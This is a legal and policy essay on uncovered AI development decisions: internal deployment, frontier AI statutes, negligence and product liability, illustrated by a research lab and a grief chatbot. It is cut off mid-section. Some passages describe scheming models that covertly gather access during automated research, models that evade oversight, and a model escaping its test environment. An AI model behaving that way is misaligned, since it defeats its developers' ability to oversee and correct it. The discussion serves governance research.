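# Governing AI development where no law or expert self-regulatory body applies

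## Which AI development decisions no specific rule covers

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make many "uncovered decisions", which no specific law, court precedent or professional body settles. These arise throughout AI development, which means designing, training, testing and internally using an AI system, as distinct from offering it to the public. Other dangerous work involves fewer of them. A company must satisfy a regulator with clinical trial results before it can sell a new drug, and a surgeon who ignores the profession's rules can lose the licence to practise. An AI company needs no comparable permission to train a model and answers to no self-regulatory body (an industry or professional organisation that sets rules for its members, checks them and can punish breaches), although plans exist for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. General law such as negligence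 and product liability still applies, but it mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed, so the company has to decide for itself beforehand whether to go ahead, on what evidence and within what limits.

Fewer AI development decisions now fall outside specific rules. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. How much these laws leave for a company to decide depends mostly on the stage of the work and the company's size.

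### From raw text to a product

Developing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pre-training. Engineers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run is expensive and needs a lot of computing power, so senior management usually decides whether to start one, while research leads choose the data and the design.

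The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software or answering a chemistry question. A person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of a modern model's ability to work through long tasks on its own comes from this stage. Research teams make many small choices about which tasks to include and what to reward, and few of those choices reach a board.

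Testing overlaps with both. Staff measure what the model can do, including harmful things such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and check whether the safeguards hold. These tests can underestimate a model, which may turn out more capable once somebody finds a better way to prompt it or gives it better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

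Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. It begins when someone gives employees access, and no physical change marks the start. A model that researchers were studying one day can be writing the company's code the next. The person who grants access may be a research manager who has no part in release decisions. Release to the public or to business customers normally needs the agreement of top executives, and it is often when outsiders first learn that the model exists.

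The stages of AI development overlap. Staff may use an early version of a model while reinforcement learning continues, and a company may train a released model further. This makes several laws hard to apply, because they attach duties to a single moment and development often has no such moment.

### Two decisions to follow

Suppose a laboratory with several billion dollars in yearly revenue has just trained a new model, and its researchers want to use it to help build the next one. The model would suggest experiments, write the training code, run it overnight and grade the results. The tests look good, but a flaw they missed could pass into the next model through code that no human read closely. Waiting has a downside too, since a competitor may already be doing the same thing. The plan involves no customer and no release, but somebody at the laboratory still has to decide whether to go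 ahead.

The other company has six employees. A woman has uploaded eleven years of messages from her dead mother, and the company wants to sell her a chatbot that answers as her mother did. It rents access to someone else's model rather than pre-training its own, gives the model the messages and instructions on style, and tries the result on a few volunteers. The founder makes every decision, possibly in one afternoon. The mother never agreed and cannot object, and nobody knows whether talking to the chatbot will comfort the daughter or keep her from getting over the loss.

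### Five ways to lack a rule

Nobody has written rules for some AI development decisions. For example, none of the frontier model laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois limits the share of research on a new model that its predecessor may do.

In others, a rule exists but its scope excludes the case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation governs the use of personal data, but Recital 27, part of the preamble that explains the binding articles, states that the regulation does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons. Member states may make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions for what should happen to their data after death. The regulation can still apply to a chatbot made from a dead person's private messages, because those messages also contain data about other people. The mother wrote about her daughter, her sister and a neighbour,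 and those of them who are alive keep their rights. The daughter also has rights as a customer.

Two newer California laws come closer to covering the chatbot, but neither settles whether the company may imitate this particular woman in text or who could agree to it on her behalf. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. A chatbot that plays a dead parent would probably count as a companion chatbot. AB 1836 restricts digital replicas of the dead, but it covers only voice or likeness in films and recordings, and only people whose identity had commercial value.

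A rule can also plausibly cover a case while lawyers disagree about whether it does. For example, they disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, because of a few words discussed below.

Some decisions come before the relevant rule takes effect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. A laboratory that makes a decision about a model in November 2026 does so before the law applies, even if the model stays in use for years afterwards.

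Lastly, a rule may be in force while nobody enforces it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses sorted the legal problems that follow technical change into four types. New conduct may call for a new rule, people may not know how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little once the facts have changed, or an old rule may have lost its purpose. The EU data protection regulation's exclusion of dead people fits her account of a rule that covers too little, because when the EU adopted it in 2016, a dead person's messages sat in an archive and were not used to generate new replies. Delayed and unenforced rules have little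 to do with technology, and are fixed when the start date arrives or an agency hires staff.

### Why legislators waited

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic explanation of why the other gaps last in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, applies to both examples. Before the laboratory's model has done any research, nobody knows what kinds of mistakes it will introduce. Once it has written most of the code for its successor, removing that code may mean starting over. The chatbot company cannot know how mourners will react until some have used the product, and by then switching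 it off could make a customer feel that the person has died again.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to bring serious risks but could not tell what exact form they would take or how best to test for them. He says Anthropic feared that early legislation would produce paperwork and miss the real dangers. The company therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, hoping the evidence would allow better-targeted laws later. Amodei counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among these laws.

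Amodei has an obvious interest in light regulation, but his account fits the statutes, and he no longer defends the position. In the same 2026 essay he calls for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated AI research that could speed up the other risks, and for a government power to block deployment. But that power, as the essay describes it, would apply to deployment and release, some time after the laboratory in the example had made its choice.

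Disclosure answers the dilemma only if the evidence reaches the people who write the rules. When a firm never releases a model, the evidence accumulates inside the firm.

### When the model stays inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is an early and thorough treatment of internal deployment. It defines the term as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it, and describes several differences from a public release. The internal version may lack safeguards that customers' versions have, and it may have more permissions. A small group of people, or other AI systems, may have access that nobody outside the company has. The company can also use the model for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

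They argue that AI companies have an incentive to automate AI research because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour. In their account, a company that does this gets ahead, and its lead helps it automate more. At some point, it may do better to keep its best model to itself than to sell it and show competitors what it can do. The most capable systems in the world might then be used only inside the companies that built them.

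Stix and colleagues worry especially about two outcomes. In one, a company unknowingly lets a scheming model do its research, and the model gathers access and resources while it shapes later systems. A scheming model is one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the other, a company gains so much power through automated research that it threatens democratic institutions. They write that companies plausibly use internal models with minimal scrutiny, but that there is no public evidence either way. Their premise that AI would do AI companies' own work looks stronger now than when they wrote, because Amodei reports that models write most of the code at major AI companies. However, writing code under supervision falls short of running the research.

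*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds a reason why safe public products are not enough. A company's choices about which models to use internally for research determine which products exist later, and how soon, and no outsider examines those choices. The paper's main legal criticism is that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred, so a system in daily operational use can escape all obligations. This criticism fits European law better than Californian law.

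### The European Union

Most duties in the AI Act depend on one of two events. A provider places a model or system on the market when it first makes the product available commercially in the Union, and puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use there, including the provider's own use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before either event. Article 2(6) exempts, with no time limit, systems and models that a provider has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

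*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues for a narrow reading of both exemptions. It holds that the Article 2(8) exemption ends as soon as the company puts a system to use, even if customers never see it, and that a model that does anything besides research fails the other exemption's sole-purpose requirement. Apollo Research's summary of the paper also gives a counterargument. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) covers placing on the market but does not mention putting into service, so a company could argue that using such a model internally does not trigger the Act in the same way.

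It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers even the earlier stages. One version of that summary puts pre-training and post-training (the further training of a base model) outside the Act's scope. Another, in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, lists only experimentation and planning, and describes them more cautiously as activities that "do not trigger per se" the Act.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts a provider from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models, which are exempt only while a company uses them before release solely for research, development and prototyping. According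 to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use for internal processes.

If the laboratory's model only runs experiments on its successor, it seems to fall clearly within the research exemption. If it also repairs the code behind the laboratory's paid products, the exemption becomes hard to claim. And if the laboratory intends to sell the successor, one could argue that the research is essential for supplying a product. The laboratory could also argue that it isn't using the model in the Union at all if all the staff who use it work in San Francisco. A careful lawyer could argue either side. The narrow reading of the exemptions seems to me to fit the purpose of the Act better, but a firm cannot treat it as settled.

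Some duties apply before a model is on the market or cover work done before then. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk, 10^25 computing operations, and it may learn this during training. Once the model is on the market, the provider must also have documentation of its training and testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

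California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The statute (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting reinforcement learning and later modifications. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

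The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A few months earlier, Stix and colleagues had reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. California's definition excludes internal use, but the statute regulates it explicitly in other provisions. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the firm reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the firm must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic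 risk from internal use.

The laboratory in California must have a procedure and follow it, but it chooses what the procedure contains. The statute does not define "extensively", list required tests or require anybody outside the firm to agree. A thin procedure may satisfy the wording as well as a strict one. A flaw that spreads quietly from one model to the next, with no single incident to point to, may not count as a catastrophic risk. The public can check little, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislators seem to have known what they were leaving open, since they wrote in their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

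New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of "deploy" and the same duties on internal use, with a few additions. The framework must describe "in detail" how the firm handles each item. From 2027, large developers must file a statement of their owners and contact persons before developing a frontier model in the state. The state does not judge safety as part of this registration. More important in the long run, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its law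 without another vote.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits by an independent third party. The other two states do not, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. Because the framework must cover internal use, an outsider would for the first time check whether a firm follows its own rules on it. The auditor reports on compliance and internal controls, not on whether the rules are good.

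The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to submit summaries on internal use appears to begin in 2027, because the engrossed bill gives no later date for it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists this duty among the provisions of the signed law.

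Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three statutes together amount to a national standard in practice, since the big developers operate in all three states. Congress could still override the statutes. A presidential order alone generally could not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which takes into account a December 2025 executive order.

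The table shows what each of the four laws covers at each stage of development, as of late 2026. Only the European and Californian laws are binding so far.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 1 January 2027, partly 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mostly outside the Act; duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross 10^25 operations | No permission needed; framework must describe security for unreleased weights | As California, plus a filing on owners and contacts | Filing on owners and contacts from 2027; framework from 2028 |
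| Reinforcement learning | Mostly outside the Act | Computing counts towards the 10^26 threshold; no separate duty | As California | As California |
| Testing | Evaluation duties for models with systemic risk that the provider places on the market | Firm sets its own danger thresholds, publishes its approach and must follow it | As California, "in detail" | As California from 2028, plus a yearly audit |
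| Internal deployment | Disputed | Framework must cover review before extensive internal use; regular summaries to the state | As California | Summaries apparently from 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Release | Documentation for all general-purpose models; risk assessment, incident reporting and security for those with systemic risk | Transparency report by the day of release | As California | As California, apparently from 2027 |

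The chatbot company does not appear in the three American columns because it trains no frontier model and earns far less than $500 million. In the EU, its main duty under the Act is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, which the daughter already knows.

### One company, two documents

OpenAI separates what the law requires from what it adds voluntarily more explicitly than most firms do. On 28 May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework to address California's statute and the EU's Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages severe risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal computing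 thresholds.

For the risk that models circumvent oversight, the legal document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, but it does not specify which cases. It treats self-improvement as part of the risk of losing control over a model and sorts that risk into tiers. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control. The company may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable.

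The split matters legally because California requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has named the new document as that framework. Departing from the Preparedness Framework would not by itself breach this duty, although a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law. The split may be a way to prevent the state from enforcing OpenAI's more ambitious promises. It may also be the only arrangement under which the company's lawyers would let it make them, since a firm that can be penalized for breaking any promise will promise less. Both are probably true to some degree. The division is awkward for the laboratory's question because the new document refers the reader to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

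## What general law demands when no specific rule exists

A state cannot normally prosecute or fine a firm for breaking a rule that did not exist, but people the firm harms can still sue it for compensation under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Tort law applies to new activities as well as old ones. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to make it good, and American and English courts reach much the same result through case law.

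In 1931, a trial judge held the owner of two American tugboats liable for lost cargo barges even though no statute required the tugs to carry radio receivers. The *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, but neither tug had a working receiver. The radio statute covered steamers with 50 or more people aboard, and it dealt with transmitters for calling for help. Coxe (1931) explained in *The T.J. Hooper* that the standard a vessel must meet does not depend on statutes and changes as knowledge and equipment improve.

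### Negligence and foreseeable harm

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

The duty is easy to show between a company and its customer, or between a tug owner and the people whose barges it tows, but harder to show when someone else directly causes the harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders escaped from an island work camp after the three officers in charge had gone to bed, and damaged nearby yachts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could owe the yacht owners a duty because such damage was a likely result of letting the boys escape. A court might reason similarly about a laboratory whose model gets out of its test environment and damages a stranger's computers.

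But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), an inspection society passed a cracked ship as fit to sail after repairs, and the ship sank. The same court held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. Outside evaluators who approve an AI model might benefit from that precedent.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Learned Hand, the American judge who also decided the tugboat appeal, proposed a test for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose one in 1,000 customers of the chatbot company would suffer a psychological injury worth $200,000, an expected loss of $200 per customer. If a screening call costs $30 and prevents half of these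 injuries, it saves $100 per customer, and leaving it out is negligent. If the true rate is one in 20,000, the call saves only $5, and a reasonable company may skip it. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why breach is hard to judge for a novel product, since nobody knows the rate of injury.

Causation was unusually easy to prove in the tugboat case. Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with similar tows, and all four took shelter behind the Delaware breakwater before the storm. Three of their captains testified that radio forecasts had influenced them. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have gone in too if he had heard the forecasts. A new AI system will hardly ever have such a good comparison.

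The coal owners could recover their losses, but the barge owner recovered only half of its loss from the tugs because it had sent out barges unfit for the voyage.

Foreseeability also limits how far liability extends. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour, and the oil later caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's charterer was not liable for the fire, because a reasonable person would not have expected furnace oil to burn on water. Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords held that a defendant can be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not.

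The test is what a reasonable person in the firm's position would have foreseen. A founder who never considered whether mourners might get worse cannot use that as a defence if a reasonable founder would have. But a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen usually falls outside negligence, however bad the result.

### When a whole industry leaves out a precaution

Coxe, the trial judge, based the duty to carry a radio on custom. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had sets, and Coxe concluded that carrying one was almost universal. The appeal judges upheld his decision but read the evidence differently. Only one company supplied its tugs with receivers, and elsewhere captains brought their own or did without. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) found "no custom at all" but concluded that this did not excuse the owner. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable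 practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

This rule was broader than the case needed. Some tugs did have working radios, so Hand could have relied only on his finding that their owners were right and the others too slack. Later courts still adopted the broad version. In 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin cited Hand's opinion for the point that industry norms may fall short of reasonable prudence. But courts do not use the rule lightly. In a 1996 case about boat building, a federal appeals court warned against finding, without good reason, that a whole industry had lagged.

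If one AI laboratory has a person read all the training code its models write, a competitor that skips this review cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that most laboratories skip it too. But Hand also stressed that a radio receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of certain dangers. Few AI safety measures have a comparable record, and a court would probably hesitate to call a firm negligent for leaving out a measure that might not have worked.

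Custom can also raise the standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the voluntary accord leading AI companies recently signed with the White House could become an industry standard that courts treat as legal custom. It could then affect laboratories that never signed. Courts would have to decide this, which takes time.

*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes the conventional view that physicians' customary practices determine the standard of care, a privilege other occupations lack. Courts sometimes held physicians to a higher standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found eye specialists negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test patients that young.

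The privilege has since weakened. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Its newest one on malpractice defines reasonable care as the care that similar medical providers regard as competent. *Regarded as Competent* points out that doctors' customary practice is now evidence of that standard, no longer the standard itself. According to the Institute, juries can sometimes override customary practice, though peers' opinions still count for a great deal. AI developers, who have no licensing body, have even less reason to expect a court to defer to their customary practices.

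### Defective products

Negligence liability depends on what the firm did, while product liability depends on the product itself. Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May 2026). Member states must write the new directive into national law by then. Article 4 lists software as a product. The recitals add that this includes AI systems, even when customers only reach them over the internet, but that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product.

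Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Invasion of privacy or discrimination does not by itself trigger liability.

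Outsiders have difficulty proving a defect in an AI system, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

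For an unprecedented product, the most important defence is the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under Recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew, so a small company has to meet the same test as a large one.

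The defence depends on whether knowledge of the danger was "accessible". When the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the old directive in 1997, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro gave the example of research that a scholar in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal. He argued that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about it. By the same reasoning, knowledge of a danger that only a rival AI laboratory has found and kept secret would probably not count as accessible. A firm could hardly use the defence for a danger that its own testers had written down.

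The new directive narrows the defence for software. Under the 1985 text, the defence depended on what was known when the product went into circulation. Article 11 now also covers the period in which the product stays within the manufacturer's control, including while the manufacturer can still update it. A company that keeps running a chatbot after researchers have shown that it is dangerous probably cannot rely on what was known at launch. Member states can keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and can add new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it. Finland and Luxembourg already excluded the defence under the old directive.

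The laboratory from the first example could be liable even before it sells anything. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, but "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and putting into service means first commercial use in the Union, even free of charge. A laboratory using a model in Paris might therefore be covered, while one using it only in San Francisco would not be. In either case, if the model leaves a flaw in its successor and the laboratory sells the successor in Europe, the laboratory is liable for any defect in that product, even though no rule covered the research.

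American product liability is mostly state law, and many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. In those states, a novel risk can defeat the claim without a separate defence. Whether software counts as a product is less settled in the United States than in Europe.

### What directors have to oversee

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to oversee serious risks. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which involved a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about legal compliance. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, which is difficult to prove.

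In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim of this kind get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject, and management did not tell it about positive listeria tests. Regulators had inspected the factories, but the court held that this did not show any effort by the board to monitor food safety, which was central to a company whose only product was ice cream.

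An AI laboratory's board may not have the same duty regarding dangerous models that Blue Bell's board had regarding food safety. Blue Bell operated under food safety laws, and *Caremark* claims are strongest when a company has broken the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to see a business risk. A decision that no specific law covers may be more like Citigroup's than Blue Bell's. But California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a laboratory that ignores its framework breaks a statute, which makes the comparison with Blue Bell stronger.

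Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money recovered normally goes to the company. The founder of the chatbot company probably controls the board and most of the shares, so nobody is likely to sue.

### Breaking a public safety promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without a specific rule for each technology. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger, the statement may be deceptive. The commission can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Cato Institute argues that public commitments by AI laboratories could let the commission punish laboratories that break them, but that the White House accord leaves the sanctions unclear.

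Past practice suggests that a first broken promise may cost a company little. In 2012 Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users about their privacy, accepting an order but paying no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Promises about purely internal use would be harder to enforce, because the commission would have to show that they mattered to consumers.

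### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after using the service. No statute on companion chatbots covered the case. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she relied on older law, including negligence, strict product liability, wrongful death and Florida's law against unfair trade practices. The company also relied on older law, arguing that its chatbots were new but the principles requiring dismissal were "long settled", above all the constitutional protection of speech.

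Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and asked why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She was not prepared to hold that they did "at this stage". Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not ideas or expressions within it. The EU directive draws a similar line between software and information. An early report headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* made the ruling sound firmer than it was.

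*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the ruling on the speech question a mistake. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, found it odd that the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. An appeal court might well have disagreed with her.

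The case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its two founders and Google. Four other cases settled as well. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. According to the most recent account, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* from the lawsuit-tracking site OpenClassActions, the terms are confidential, other suits continue and no court has found a defendant liable in them. The case shows that a court will try applying existing legal categories to a chatbot, but it leaves open whether this design was defective or caused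 the death. A trial judge's preliminary ruling also does not bind other courts.

### The chatbot that imitates a dead mother

The chatbot company clearly owes the daughter a duty of care, since she is its customer. It would struggle to argue that emotional harm was unforeseeable. Fortune (2026) cites experts who argue that a chatbot's human-like manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds. This company sells a chatbot with all three features to people who have just lost someone. It cannot cite an established custom among makers of such chatbots, because none exists, and Hand's reasoning suggests that a custom of doing nothing would not help much anyway. A reasonable company would at least consider asking customers about their mental health, watching for signs of crisis and giving them an easy way to stop.

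Causation is the weak point of a negligence claim. The daughter was already grieving, and some people remain in severe grief for years without any chatbot. There is no one in nearly the same position who took the other course, as there was for the tugboat captains. Damage is a problem too, because courts in many American states restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm.

The EU directive would help her more if the company launched the chatbot in the EU after 8 December 2026. She would need a medically recognised injury to get compensation. The recitals refer to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which now includes prolonged grief disorder, so a diagnosis could qualify but ordinary sadness would not. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that the chatbot's defect was a likely cause. A notice that the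 chatbot is not really her mother would not make a defective product safe, and under Article 15 the company could not use its terms of service to exclude liability.

The company might argue that the chatbot's messages caused the harm, and that messages are information, not a product. She would answer that the harm came from the software's design, such as a persona that begs her not to log off. Her argument seems stronger because the company sells a system that generates replies, not a fixed text, but courts have not yet decided the point. She could also sue the supplier of the underlying model if that model was defective, and the two companies would then be jointly liable for the whole loss.

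The development-risk defence would probably fail for emotional dependence, which people had discussed long before the launch. It is more plausible for an effect that nobody has described, such as the chatbot slowly replacing the daughter's real memories of her mother. Testing the product on only a few volunteers would not settle whether the defence applies, because that depends on what anyone could have discovered at the time.

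If the company advertises that its chatbot helps people heal, the FTC would expect it to have evidence for the claim, but its only evidence comes from a few volunteers.

None of these claims protects the mother, because she has suffered no injury that the directive covers and never bought anything. Tort and product liability law have the least to offer on the objection most people would raise first, that she did not agree.

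### Harm that liability law misses

Critics of relying on liability argue that it comes too late. Garcia could sue only after her son had died, and the case ended 15 months later without a decision on the design. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argues that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, partly because of disputes over what counts as harm and who may sue. Another obstacle is Section 230, an American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether the statute also protects a company from claims over text generated by its own model. Courts can sometimes order a firm to stop before any harm occurs, but only if someone outside the firm knows about the plan, which is unlikely for internal deployment.

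Liability can still influence a decision in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. How strong that reason is depends on how much the firm can lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the chatbot company owns $400,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance of harm worth $10 million. The expected harm is $100,000, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $4,000. It would not spend $20,000 to remove the risk, although society as a whole would gain if it did.

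The laboratory has the same problem on a larger scale, since it could pay for a $1 billion accident but not for a pandemic. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would help victims, and insurers might demand precautions. The directive permits but does not require member states to set up such funds where a manufacturer is insolvent.

The objection about untraceable harm is harder to answer. If the laboratory's model introduces a subtle flaw into its successor, and the successor passes it to a third model, a customer harmed years later may not know there is anything to sue over. The directive's easier rules of proof only help people who already suspect the product. The right to compensation also ends ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Harm spread thinly over millions of people may never reach a court, because nobody loses enough to sue.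 General law thus gives the chatbot company a fairly strong reason to be careful, up to the value of its assets, but gives the laboratory a much weaker reason to avoid the kind of mistake that matters most in its decision.

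## What an expert self-regulatory body is and why AI development has lacked one

Lawsuits come after harm has happened, but some industries and professions try to prevent it through a body of their own experts, who can examine work while it is under way. Stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators answer to such bodies. AI developers do not, although three of the largest are trying to set one up.

### The powers that make such a body

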